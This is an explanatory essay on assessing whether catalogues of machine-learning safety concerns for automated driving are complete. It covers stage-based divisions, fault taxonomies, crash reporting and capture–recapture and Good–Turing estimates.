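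Ashmore and colleagues use such grids to sort methods that help developers achieve these properties. Someone compiling a catalogue could instead ask how each activity might spoil each property. That makes 16 questions for data management, 16 for model learning and 9 for verification, or 41 in all. The stages would then help generate the entries, whereas the 24-entry list from Siemens and Munich used stages to label hazards found elsewhere.

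For example, one question is how preprocessing might make data less accurate. Preprocessing includes labelling, and labellers may disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Another is how augmentation, the creation of additional examples, might make data less relevant. If the examples come from a simulator, the network may learn the simulator's peculiarities.

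The survey also describes problems that have no entry of their own among the fourteen concerns. An attacker can plant examples in a public dataset that make the network misbehave on particular inputs. A network built from an existing one can inherit its faults. Training data can contain clues that will be missing when the network is used, such as patient numbers that look different for people already diagnosed. Broader entries in the Bosch list could arguably cover these problems, but a developer who read only the headings might not think of them.

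This survey became the initial basis for the AMLAS process, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS adds two stages before data management, for a total of six. The first is for deciding what the component must do to keep the system safe, and the second is for translating this into requirements that a model can meet.

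Mistakes can arise in that translation. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Its detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers turn these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. Because a good result on one requirement could offset a poor result on another, they must then show that a network with this score meets all three.

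The number of stages is partly a matter of convenience. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) uses three phases: development, acquisition and sustainment. Using more stages may prompt more questions, but the stages still cover the same process.

### Complete divisions with incomplete contents

If a division is exhaustive, every concern within its scope falls into one of its parts, but people may not have noticed every concern. For example, the term F − D includes every possible difference between the development data and the road, even those caused by vehicles that nobody has invented yet, but a list of such differences can still be short.

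The stop-sign example shows how this can happen even in a careful analysis. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions that the detector must withstand: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, partly hidden signs and damaged signs. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the developers must collect data for every combination that can occur. Snow is not on the list, so they could do all of this without collecting any pictures of it. The list is only an illustration, and AMLAS requires developers to justify their choice of conditions. But that justification relies on domain experts, so the division does not remove the need for expert judgement.

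The grids have a similar weakness because their columns are properties that Ashmore and colleagues derived from the research they surveyed. A team can check the rows, which are development activities, against its own work, but the grids as a whole are, at most, complete relative to that research. Ashmore and colleagues also acknowledge that knowledge of what typically goes wrong is limited. Testers of conventional software have decades of experience with errors such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. For machine learning, researchers have identified only a few typical errors and often don't know how to detect or correct them.

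One response is to divide the parts further. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish inputs that occur in normal operation, inputs caused by a failure elsewhere in the system, and inputs from an attacker. For example, a fly on the camera lens belongs to normal operation, and a cracked lens is a failure. These categories are a useful reminder for anyone who has thought only about weather and traffic. However, measuring how completely a dataset covers either normal operation or attacks is an unsolved problem, according to the survey.

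A team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Paterson and colleagues report that hazardous conditions emerged during deployment that the team had not identified at the design stage. In one case, the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis. AMLAS already had a suitable stage for this hazard, but nobody had thought of it when they worked through that stage.

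### Interactions between parts

Some failures need two causes from different parts, and a list made by examining each part separately can miss the combination. For example, a network can reproduce labelling mistakes, but this failure requires both mislabelled training data and a network that learns the mistakes. Nakkiran and Bansal report in *Distributional Generalization* (2020) that when 30% of the dogs in a set of training images were labelled as cats, the trained network classified roughly 30% of the dogs in the test images as cats, and other classes were unaffected.

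Suppose that every image shows one pedestrian, that 2% of the development images are foggy, and that the labellers overlook the fainter half of the pedestrians in fog. The network learns to miss them too and makes no other errors. It agrees with every label in the test set, so T is 0, but it misses 1% of pedestrians when measured against correct labels. If the car is then sold in a region where 30% of images are foggy, the network misses 15% of pedestrians there.

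In the sum, label error accounts for 1 of these 15 percentage points and distribution shift for the other 14. An engineer trying to reduce the larger term might collect more foggy images and send them to the same labelling staff, which would not help. The split also depends on the order of the terms. Comparing correct and actual labels in the field instead of in the development data would attribute all 15 points to label error. Both calculations are correct, but the failure comes from the combination of bad labels and fog.

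Czarnecki and Salay describe several such links. If the definition of a pedestrian is unclear, developers may choose unsuitable scenes and labellers may disagree more often. Poor coverage of situations then makes the model more uncertain. These links follow the diagram's arrows, so analysts can look for them, but other combinations are less obvious. Fourteen concerns form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and few teams could analyse them all.

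Testing the assembled system is more practical. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the network with one software library, but the car's hardware needs a lighter version of the network that stores its parameters less precisely. The network and the hardware may each work well on their own but perform worse together. AMLAS therefore has developers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. This can reveal an interaction that nobody predicted, if it affects something the tests measure.

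## Collecting failures and sorting them into causes

Analysts can also start from past failures. They first decide what counts as a failure, such as a crash, a wrong prediction or a bug that a developer has fixed. Then they gather cases, trace each one to a cause and group similar causes. Finally, people who did not build the grouping check it against their own experience. This approach is attractive because a failure can point to a concern nobody had thought to look for. The resulting list can be complete for the collected cases, provided the analysts found the right cause for each.

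### Faults in deep-learning programs

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow for faults in programs built with three popular deep-learning frameworks. They excluded ordinary programming mistakes. In a trial sample of 100 items from GitHub, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning, so the team kept only items containing at least one of 105 words such as "layer" and "train".

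At least two of the researchers then examined each of 1,059 items and labelled the cause. Only 149 items described a relevant fault. The team also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, whose answers supplied another 226 examples. The finished taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five main groups. The two sources produced very different results, as the number of examples of some common faults shows:

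| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Data arranged in the wrong dimensions | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of the framework's functions | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of training data | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in training data | 1 | 12 |

The last two faults have counterparts in the safety concern catalogues, and the team would have almost entirely missed them without the interviews. Programmers can post an error message on a forum and ask for help, but a forum can't do much for someone with too few images. But the interviewers asked directly about training data, which probably explains some of the difference.

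The team stopped labelling after a round in which they found no new groups of faults, although they still found 13 new types within the existing groups. The interviews then added 27 more types and two new subgroups, so neither the types nor the groups were complete when labelling stopped.

To check the taxonomy, the researchers surveyed 21 other developers, 13 of them personal contacts. For each of 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half of the respondents had experienced a fault of that kind. Respondents also suggested seven faults they thought were missing. The researchers judged that three were general coding problems, one was an effect rather than a cause, and three already had a place in the taxonomy. These judgements may well be right, but the researchers were assessing their own taxonomy.

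The researchers used only forum questions with an accepted answer, to make sure someone had solved the problem. This makes the causes more reliable but leaves out faults that nobody could explain. None of the five main groups covers changes in the world after training, which a developer would rarely notice while writing the program.

Even a successful repair may not identify the cause. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) used the 92 types to classify repairs, and assigned several types when a developer had changed several things, such as the loss function and part of the last layer. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) also counted each defect in such combined faults separately. A repair of this kind shows that the changes together fixed the problem, but not whether all of them were necessary.

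### Bugs in driving software

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined Apollo and Autoware, two open-source automated driving systems. They searched for accepted code changes with words such as "fix" or "error" in the title or tags, and two researchers analysed each change. They started with root causes from earlier studies and added new ones where necessary. They classified 499 bugs by 13 root causes and 20 symptoms.

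Their results show how hard it is to infer a cause from a symptom. Incorrect algorithms, the most common cause, produced 16 of the 20 symptoms, and the 42 bugs that affected the vehicle's speed had eight different causes, including wrong calculations, missing checks and memory errors. The researchers could tell these causes apart because they had the code, the repair and the developers' discussion, and could not have done so just by seeing the car drive too fast.

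None of the 13 causes concerns training, so a network that misses pedestrians because of poor training images has no obvious place among them. Developers may fix such a network by retraining it, which a search for bug fixes could easily miss. Most of the 499 bugs are faults in the ordinary sense, which Abrecht and colleagues exclude from their catalogue. In another collection, described in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, into model, planning and control, car interface, hardware and user interface bugs. The model class covers the network, but it identifies only where a bug is, not what caused it.

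In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) applied the list of 13 causes to a larger collection of 1,331 bug fixes in the same two systems. They had to add only two causes, one for syntax, naming and typing errors and one for problems with software that the system depends on. They also consulted outside researchers and developers from both projects about how they had grouped the repairs, and relabelled some cases as a result.

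That is a fairly good result for the original list, but the teams shared two members, and the later study included only fixes that changed a single file. Garcia and colleagues had found that repairing an incorrect algorithm took 104 lines of code on average, so the later study may have left out some of the more complicated bugs.

### Public incident and crash reports

Most companies do not publish their code or their repairs, so outsiders have to work from public reports. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and failures involving AI systems of all kinds. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes classifying its entries by the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of the failure. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and often know the technology, but they seldom know the exact cause.

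Annotators infer the cause of each failure. They look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, consider what technology those systems used, and apply their own expertise. They mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the incident report, and explain their reasoning. They can also create new labels for causes that the existing ones don't cover.

In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". This figure appears to include the goals, so the share for causes alone is probably higher. Annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident, which may mean that failures have several causes, or that annotators could not choose between possible ones. Annotators who use earlier incidents as a guide may also be more likely to repeat earlier mistakes, such as wrongly blaming biased data for a translation error.

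In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it. The third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending and modifying the data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) was among those that responded.

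PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises the main criteria. The crash must have happened on a public road, with the system engaged at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, and had a listed consequence such as a death, a journey to hospital or an airbag deployment. These criteria help the agency learn of crashes quickly and respond to those that raise safety concerns. They describe what happened to the vehicle and the people, so a company can report a crash that meets them all without explaining what went wrong inside a network.

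In the 2010s, California began collecting reports of disengagements, which are occasions during testing when a self-driving car's automated system switches off or the test driver takes over. These can include failures that never led to a crash, but the takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done next. A company with cautious test drivers may report more disengagements than a company with a worse system.

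### An expert list checked against accidents

In a German research project on automated driving in cities, experts instead wrote a list first and then looked for its entries in accident records. In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) call the entries "criticality phenomena", meaning factors associated with increased danger in traffic, such as a slippery road or a parked van that hides a pedestrian. Most of these are closer to triggering conditions than to safety concerns, but checking a list against accident records could work for either.

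The experts identified 166 candidate phenomena that matter in ordinary traffic. Babisch and colleagues, in *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), translated them into queries for GIDAS, a large German database of accidents that investigators document and reconstruct in detail. The researchers found 116 of the phenomena in its records of urban accidents involving passenger cars. The other 50 may not have occurred in those accidents, or the database may have no suitable field for them.

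Neurohr and colleagues report 15,417 accidents, but their chart and percentages are based on 12,997. Schoenawa and Neurohr also use 12,997 in *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*. Only 94 of the 12,997 accidents (0.7%) contained none of the phenomena, and the average was about six per accident.

Matching over 99% of accidents doesn't show that the list is nearly complete, because many of its entries are very broad. "Intersecting planned trajectories", where two road users' paths cross, applies to 55% of the accidents. If a driver fell asleep and hit a car at an intersection, the accident would count as covered even if the list had no entry for tiredness. The 94 unmatched accidents are more useful for finding omissions, because researchers could read them one by one and look for something they have in common. Schoenawa and Neurohr recommend studying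 accidents with very few or very many phenomena.

The check also shows only that a phenomenon was present, not that it caused the accident. When the researchers ranked the phenomena by associated risk, strong braking came first, at 476 accidents per billion kilometres. Drivers often brake hard because they are already in danger, so in many of these accidents the braking was probably an effect of the danger.

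Neurohr and colleagues therefore treat the search for causes as a separate step. Analysts draw a diagram of what they believe causes a phenomenon and how that phenomenon increases danger, then test the diagram against data. For a slippery road, the diagram includes the weather, the air temperature and how wet the road is. This method takes much more work than a database query, and the result depends on whether the analysts included the right factors.

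The project assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that each leaves traces in a growing body of data. Neurohr and colleagues think their results support this, but not conclusively. The second assumption is plausible for rain or a parked van, which an investigator can record at the scene, but much less so for a mislabelled training image.

### From a crash back to a concern

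Tracing a failure to its cause is the step most likely to go wrong, because a report describes the outcome and a catalogue has to list a cause inside the network or its development. For example, Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident that matched 16 phenomena, including night, rain, a slippery road, poor lane markings, dark clothing, a pedestrian crossing the road, and a road user running a red light.

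GIDAS covers ordinary traffic, but if an automated car had been involved and its log showed that the network never detected the pedestrian, at least five of the fourteen concerns in the 2024 Bosch catalogue could explain the failure.

| Possible concern | How it could explain the missed pedestrian | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | The training data had few pedestrians in dark clothing on rainy nights | The training images |
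| Insufficient labelling quality | Labellers had overlooked such pedestrians | The images and their labels |
| Brittleness | Reflections from the wet road changed the output | The network and the recording, to test small changes |
| Domain mismatch | The car's camera sees less in the dark than the one used for training | Images from both cameras |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | A good average score hid poor results for pedestrians at night | Test results for each condition |

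The accident report fits all five, and more than one could be true. Everything in the last column belongs to the manufacturer. Without the log, an outsider could not even tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or the car detected them and failed to stop on the wet road.

This uncertainty can make a catalogue look more complete than it is. An analyst who has to choose from a list will usually find something that fits, especially if the entries are broad. If the real cause is not on the list, the analyst may still file the case under a broad entry such as "insufficient coverage", and nobody will notice that a cause is missing.

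People with access to a driving system can diagnose its accidents better than an outsider with a two-page crash report, because they can experiment on the system. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) propose a method that changes both the physical scene and the driving system to find which object triggered an accident and which wrong setting was responsible. They tried it on 12 categories of accident. Because the method looks for wrong settings, finding a problem in the training data would require a different experiment.

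### Failures that never enter the record

Reporting thresholds remove many cases before anyone can analyse them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises a change to the US order for Level 2 systems. Companies now have to report a crash in which the vehicle needed towing only if the crash also involved a death, a journey to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The new rule could therefore account for some of any fall in reports after June 2025.

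Such a threshold affects some concerns more than others. A network that misjudges the distance to parked cars might cause many slow collisions that damage vehicles but injure nobody. Under the current rule, most of these collisions would not have to be reported for a Level 2 system, although the same weakness could kill someone at a higher speed.

Near misses are even harder to find. If a network overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no crash to report, and the passengers may not notice anything. Yet the network has failed in the same way as in a fatal accident. Near misses are probably much more common than crashes, so leaving them out wastes much of the available evidence.

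Where the vehicles drive also matters. A fleet that operates in a few warm cities can drive millions of kilometres without producing any evidence about snow. Its long record is good evidence of how often known problems occur in those cities, but much weaker evidence of what might happen elsewhere.

Collections of software bugs also depend on what counts as a safety problem. Garcia and colleagues found only five bugs (1%) that developers had explicitly reported as safety or security problems. But 140 bugs directly affected driving, and the researchers considered many of these likely to be safety-critical. A search for the word "safety" alone would have missed nearly all of them.

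### Why field monitoring is still necessary

A collection can include a failure only after it has happened. If a failure requires a rare combination of conditions, it may not occur until a large fleet has been on the road for years, and it may hurt someone when it does. Collecting faults during development is safer, because developers can find wrong labels before anyone drives the car. But they still learn only from the situations in their data and tests.

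This is one reason ISO 21448 requires field monitoring. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the monitoring is meant to check whether the manufacturer's earlier risk estimate was correct and to identify new risks as the vehicles' surroundings change. A list that was adequate at release could therefore become inadequate later.

A manufacturer that monitors its own fleet can avoid some of the problems with public reports. It can examine the training data, rerun the network on recorded images and check possible causes like those in the table. It can also set a much lower threshold than a regulator, for instance by saving a recording whenever a car brakes hard or two sensors disagree.

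A failure is recorded only if something triggers the recording. A network that overlooks a pedestrian does not register a mistake, so the manufacturer needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a person who reports the incident. If the camera and the laser scanner both miss the same dark object and nobody gets hurt, the monitoring system may save nothing.

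## Estimating how many concerns are missing

Nobody can count the concerns missing from a catalogue by reading it, so engineers have borrowed two estimation methods from biologists, who use the animals they have caught to estimate how many they have not. One method uses the overlap between separately made lists, and the other uses how often new types of failure still turn up.

### Capture–recapture

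To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, tag them, release them and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, apply this method to lists of hazards. If two lists have n1 and n2 entries and share m of them, the estimated total is:

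N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one team lists 20 concerns, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 concerns, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all concerns, its 20 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different concerns, so about five are missing from both.

With lists this short, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 10.5 missing concerns if the teams shared 8 concerns instead of 10, and 2 if they shared 12.

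The method assumes that the teams worked independently, that all concerns are equally easy to find, and that an analyst can tell which entries match. The lists also have to cover the same subject.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|
| One team has read the other's list, or both have read the same sources | Too low |
| The teams divide the subject between them | Too high |
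| Both teams find the obvious concerns and miss the obscure ones | Too low |
| Concerns that are easy for one team are hard for the other | Too high |
| The analyst overlooks matches because the wording differs | Too high |
| The analyst matches entries that describe different concerns | Too low |
| One list covers topics that the other excludes | Too high |

The estimate can be badly wrong if some concerns are easier to find than others, even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose there are 60 concerns. Every team finds the 20 obvious ones and has a one in four chance of finding each of the other 40. On average, each team lists 30 concerns, and 22.5 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 40. Together the lists contain 37.5 different concerns, so only 2.5 seem to be missing, when 22.5 actually are.

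Caseley and colleagues give an extreme case in which one team lists 30 hazards and a second team lists 20, all of them among the 30. According to the formula, the longer list is complete. But the second team may have done a cursory analysis and found only the easy hazards.

### What separate teams find

Caseley and colleagues had unusually good conditions for testing the method. The UK Ministry of Defence was funding two companies to develop competing designs for the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard. The ministry's assessor judged their safety engineers to be similarly capable, and the companies spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). A safety auditor matched their hazard lists halfway through the project phase, and another auditor, who had not seen the first result, matched them again at the end.

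| Comparison | Company 1 | Company 2 | Shared | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without optional extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The customer later abandoned the optional extras, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. The companies had found about 67% and 49% of the estimated total at the midpoint, and 85% and 87.5% by the end. The researchers suggest the analyses had matured, which is plausible, but the second auditor may also have matched entries more generously.

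Taken literally, the final estimate means that less than one hazard was still missing. This is probably too optimistic, because both companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may well have missed the same hazards. The hazards that only one company listed were also ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration (company 1) and inadequate ventilation (company 2).

In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step and lists what could go wrong at each step. The teams identified the same main steps, but their lists of failures overlapped little.

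Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. The other nine were of types that neither team had listed. Two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route, and seven involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Comparing the two lists could not have revealed that missed doses were absent, because capture–recapture estimates only how many entries are missing and assumes that the missing ones resemble those found.

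The researchers also showed the results to other hospital staff, but only three of the 56 people they contacted sent comments. One of the three pointed out further omissions, including checks for allergies and a record of the patient's weight and age.

Using several methods may help reduce shared omissions. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) followed a Danish chemical plant from design to start-up. A single team applied several methods in turn, so the study does not measure the overlap between independent lists. The team began with a HAZOP, then analysed operator errors by asking what would happen if somebody carried out each step too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on. It then went through a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports.

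The HAZOP was in principle a complete analysis of disturbances in the plant, but the analysis of operator errors still led to 23 changes, mainly because the operating procedures had not been available during the HAZOP. Three people then spent 20 minutes on the accident checklist and found one more hazard.

The team found about 200 significant sources of hazard that could be identified from the drawings. Checks around start-up revealed about 20 more that could not, so Taylor and colleagues estimated that the desk analyses were about 90% complete. They point out that this assumes nothing remained to be found after start-up, and only several years of operation could show whether that was true.

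One serious discovery at start-up was that a single failure in the control circuits could open a valve and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem earlier, but recorded it ambiguously and solved only part of it. So some hazards that seem to be missing may have been found but not followed up.

The study also shows how much a prompt can affect what an analysis finds. An analysis of an earlier, unbuilt design had recorded 9 possible disturbances in the distillation equipment. When the team analysed the corresponding equipment in the new design with a printed list of causes, it recorded 19. The second analysis also took longer, so the list may not explain the whole increase.

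Caseley and colleagues summarise another set of experiments, in which Suokas compared several techniques and teams and checked the results against accident reports. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it is designed to find, and 71% of those in the accident reports. In two of three studies, HAZOP teams missed at least one hazard that someone else in the experiment found. When Suokas also counted contributing events and lasting weaknesses, the share a team found fell as low as 50%. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

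That drop to 50% may be the most relevant figure for machine learning, because safety concerns are more like lasting weaknesses than accidents. The percentages themselves probably don't apply to machine learning, because a misleading labelling guideline may not appear in any diagram of a perception network, whereas a plant's drawings show its pumps.

The design of the experiments carries over better. Two teams could agree on a definition of a safety concern and a level of detail, then analyse the same network for the same operational design domain. They would finish their lists before seeing each other's, and two other people would match the entries independently. Comparing both lists with failures that neither team had seen would also help, since that was how the missed doses were found. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that analysts should know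 which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, and the unmatched entries would be a good place to start working this out.

### Comparing two catalogues

The 24-entry list by Schnitzer and colleagues and the 14-entry list by Abrecht and colleagues might seem suitable for capture–recapture, since different companies published them within about a year of each other. Applying the formula first requires matching the entries by hand. In the table, a strict match means both entries describe essentially the same problem. A lenient match means they overlap substantially but differ in cause or breadth. Each entry can match only one entry in the other list.

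| Entry in the list of 14 | Partner in the list of 24 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient labelling quality | Incorrect data labels | Strict |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Inappropriate data splitting | Strict |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Insufficient data representation | Strict |
| Distributional shift over time | Data drift | Strict |
| Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Strict |
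| Incomprehensibility | Lack of explainability | Strict |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Uncertainty concerns | Strict |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | Unreliability in corner cases | Strict |
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Lenient |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Discriminative data bias | Lenient |
| Domain mismatch | Problems of synthetic data | Lenient |
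| Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Poor model design choices | Lenient |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Inadequate performance requirements | Lenient |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None | None |

The lenient matches are debatable. For example, Abrecht and colleagues mean that nobody can specify an operational design domain in full detail, while Schnitzer and colleagues mean that developers may specify it inadequately. More careful work would solve only the second problem. Similarly, "discriminative data bias" covers only discrimination against groups of people, while the Bosch entry covers any imbalance in the data.

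The lists also differ in scope. Five of the 24 entries seem to fall outside the Bosch list's subject: privacy, documentation, transparency to end users, the degree of automation, and hardware requirements. Leaving them out changes the estimate again.

| Entries compared | Rule | Matches | Different concerns found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 14 | Strict | 8 | 30 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
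| 24 and 14 | Lenient | 13 | 25 | 25.8 | 0.8 |
| 19 and 14 | Strict | 8 | 25 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| 19 and 14 | Lenient | 13 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 |

The estimated number of missing concerns ranges from less than one to 12, depending on two debatable decisions. If someone also matched the misalignment entry to one on the longer list, the estimate would fall to zero, because the longer list would then include everything on the shorter one.

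The estimate gets worse if an entry can match more than one entry on the other list. "Domain mismatch" could also match "operational data issues", "distributional shift over time" could match "concept drift", and the entry on model building could match "over- and underfitting". That would give 16 of the 24 entries a partner, and with m = 16 the formula gives a total of 21, which is fewer than the 24 concerns already on one list. The formula works only if both lists divide the subject in the same way. In the defence project, one company listed "human error" where the other had three more specific entries, and the auditors found such cases the hardest to match.

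The estimate would not be valid even with perfect matching, because the lists are not independent. Abrecht and colleagues revised the 2020 Bosch list, and Schnitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their list of 24 concerns had expanded the same one. All eight strict matches involve Bosch entries from 2020, and Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2020 list as a source for six of them. The overlap therefore partly measures what both lists took from the 2020 list.

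Removing the inherited entries leaves too few to compare. Only two of the 14 Bosch entries have no predecessor in the 2020 list, and only 16 of the other catalogue's 24 entries do not cite that list. Under the strict rule, no entries match between these two groups, so the formula would divide by zero. Under the lenient rule, one pair matches and the estimated total is 32, but one match is too few for a usable estimate.

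Inheritance makes the estimated total too low, while the difference in scope makes it too high. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the estimate can't be used even as a minimum or a maximum. The unmatched entries are more useful than the estimate. For instance, only the longer list has an entry for untrustworthy data sources, so anyone revising the Bosch list could consider adding one.

### Discovery curves and the Good–Turing estimate

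An analyst with a collection of failures can draw a discovery curve, which shows how many types have been found after 10 failures, 20 failures and so on. The curve usually rises steeply at first, then flattens as most new failures belong to known types. *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to software by treating testing as a search for undiscovered species.

A flat curve shows only that searching the same source further would add little. In the study of deep-learning faults, for example, interviews added 27 types after online reports had stopped revealing new groups.

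The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, measures how flat the curve has become. If f1 types have occurred exactly once among n failures, the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is about:

f1 / n

To see why, suppose we remove one of the n failures at random. Its type will be missing from the remaining failures only if it occurred exactly once, and the chance of that is exactly f1 / n. The next failure to arrive has nearly the same chance of being a new type, provided it comes from the same conditions.

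Suppose engineers have sorted 200 failures of a perception network into 30 types, eight of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 8 / 200, or 4%. The engineers cannot infer from this how many types they have yet to see. There could be one unseen type that causes 4% of failures, or 400 that each cause 0.01%.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen types as about f1² / (2 × f2), where f2 is the number of types that occurred exactly twice. If four of the 30 types occurred twice, at least eight types are probably still unseen.

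Both estimates depend on how finely the engineers divide the failures. If they merged the 30 types into five broad ones, each with many failures, f1 would be zero and nothing would seem to be missing. Engineers can also file a failure with a new cause under a familiar type, which makes the estimate too low.

When f1 is zero, the Good–Turing estimate is zero too, which is too confident for a small collection. A simple bound is more cautious. Suppose a team fixes its list, then collects n new failures and finds that every one fits an entry. If the chance of an unlisted type is p for each failure, the chance of seeing none in n failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

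p = 3 / n

If a team checks 300 failures against its list of concerns and finds none of an unlisted type, it can be 95% confident that unlisted types cause less than about 1% of failures. The team has to finalize the list before examining these failures, because a list made from them would automatically cover them all.

The hospital lists failed the test, because nine of the 22 incidents (41%) were of unlisted types. Even if all 22 had been of listed types, the upper bound on the share of incidents that the lists miss would still have been about 13%.

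Neither method takes severity into account. Suppose an unlisted type causes 0.5% of failures and half of those kill someone, while only one in 1,000 of all other failures does. The unlisted type would then cause more than 70% of the deaths, yet it would have a 22% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300 failures. Taylor and colleagues recognised this problem in 1982, when they defined completeness both as the share of risk sources found and as the share of the total expected loss that comes from those sources.

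A change in the world can also invalidate both methods, because they assume that future failures come from the same conditions as past ones. When electric scooters appeared, thousands of earlier failures without a scooter gave no assurance about scooters. Updating the network or expanding the service to another city can have the same effect. Engineers can discard the older failures, but that makes n smaller and the bound weaker. Repeated failures can also inflate n. If a network misses the same parked trailer in 50 successive video frames, that should count as closer to one failure than to 50.

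### Estimates for unknown driving scenarios

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used similar statistics to ask whether a set of recordings contains every category of traffic scenario. These categories describe situations on the road, so they are closer to triggering conditions than to safety concerns. The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways, divided into three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles. They trained a neural network on 9,841 scenes to sort them into categories, and repeated this for three different numbers of categories.

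They then applied the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture card in a set. Here, the scenes are the packets and the categories are the cards. They added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to represent one that nobody has seen. They then simulated drawing scenes at random until every category appeared, and recorded how many draws were enough in 95% of the simulations. The first row of the table uses artificial data from an earlier study by Hauer and colleagues.

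| Known categories | Scenes needed if the imaginary category occurs once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (artificial data) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of the results in the first two rows are close to the simple bound of 3 / p, which is 3,000 scenes for a category that occurs once in 1,000 scenes. The large jump from 64 to 128 categories probably comes from rare known categories. A category with only one training scene would have a frequency of 1 in 9,841, and its bound would be three times 9,841, or about 29,500 scenes.

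The same 9,841 training scenes would therefore be enough to rule out a missing category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 if the network used 64 categories, but not if it used 128. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

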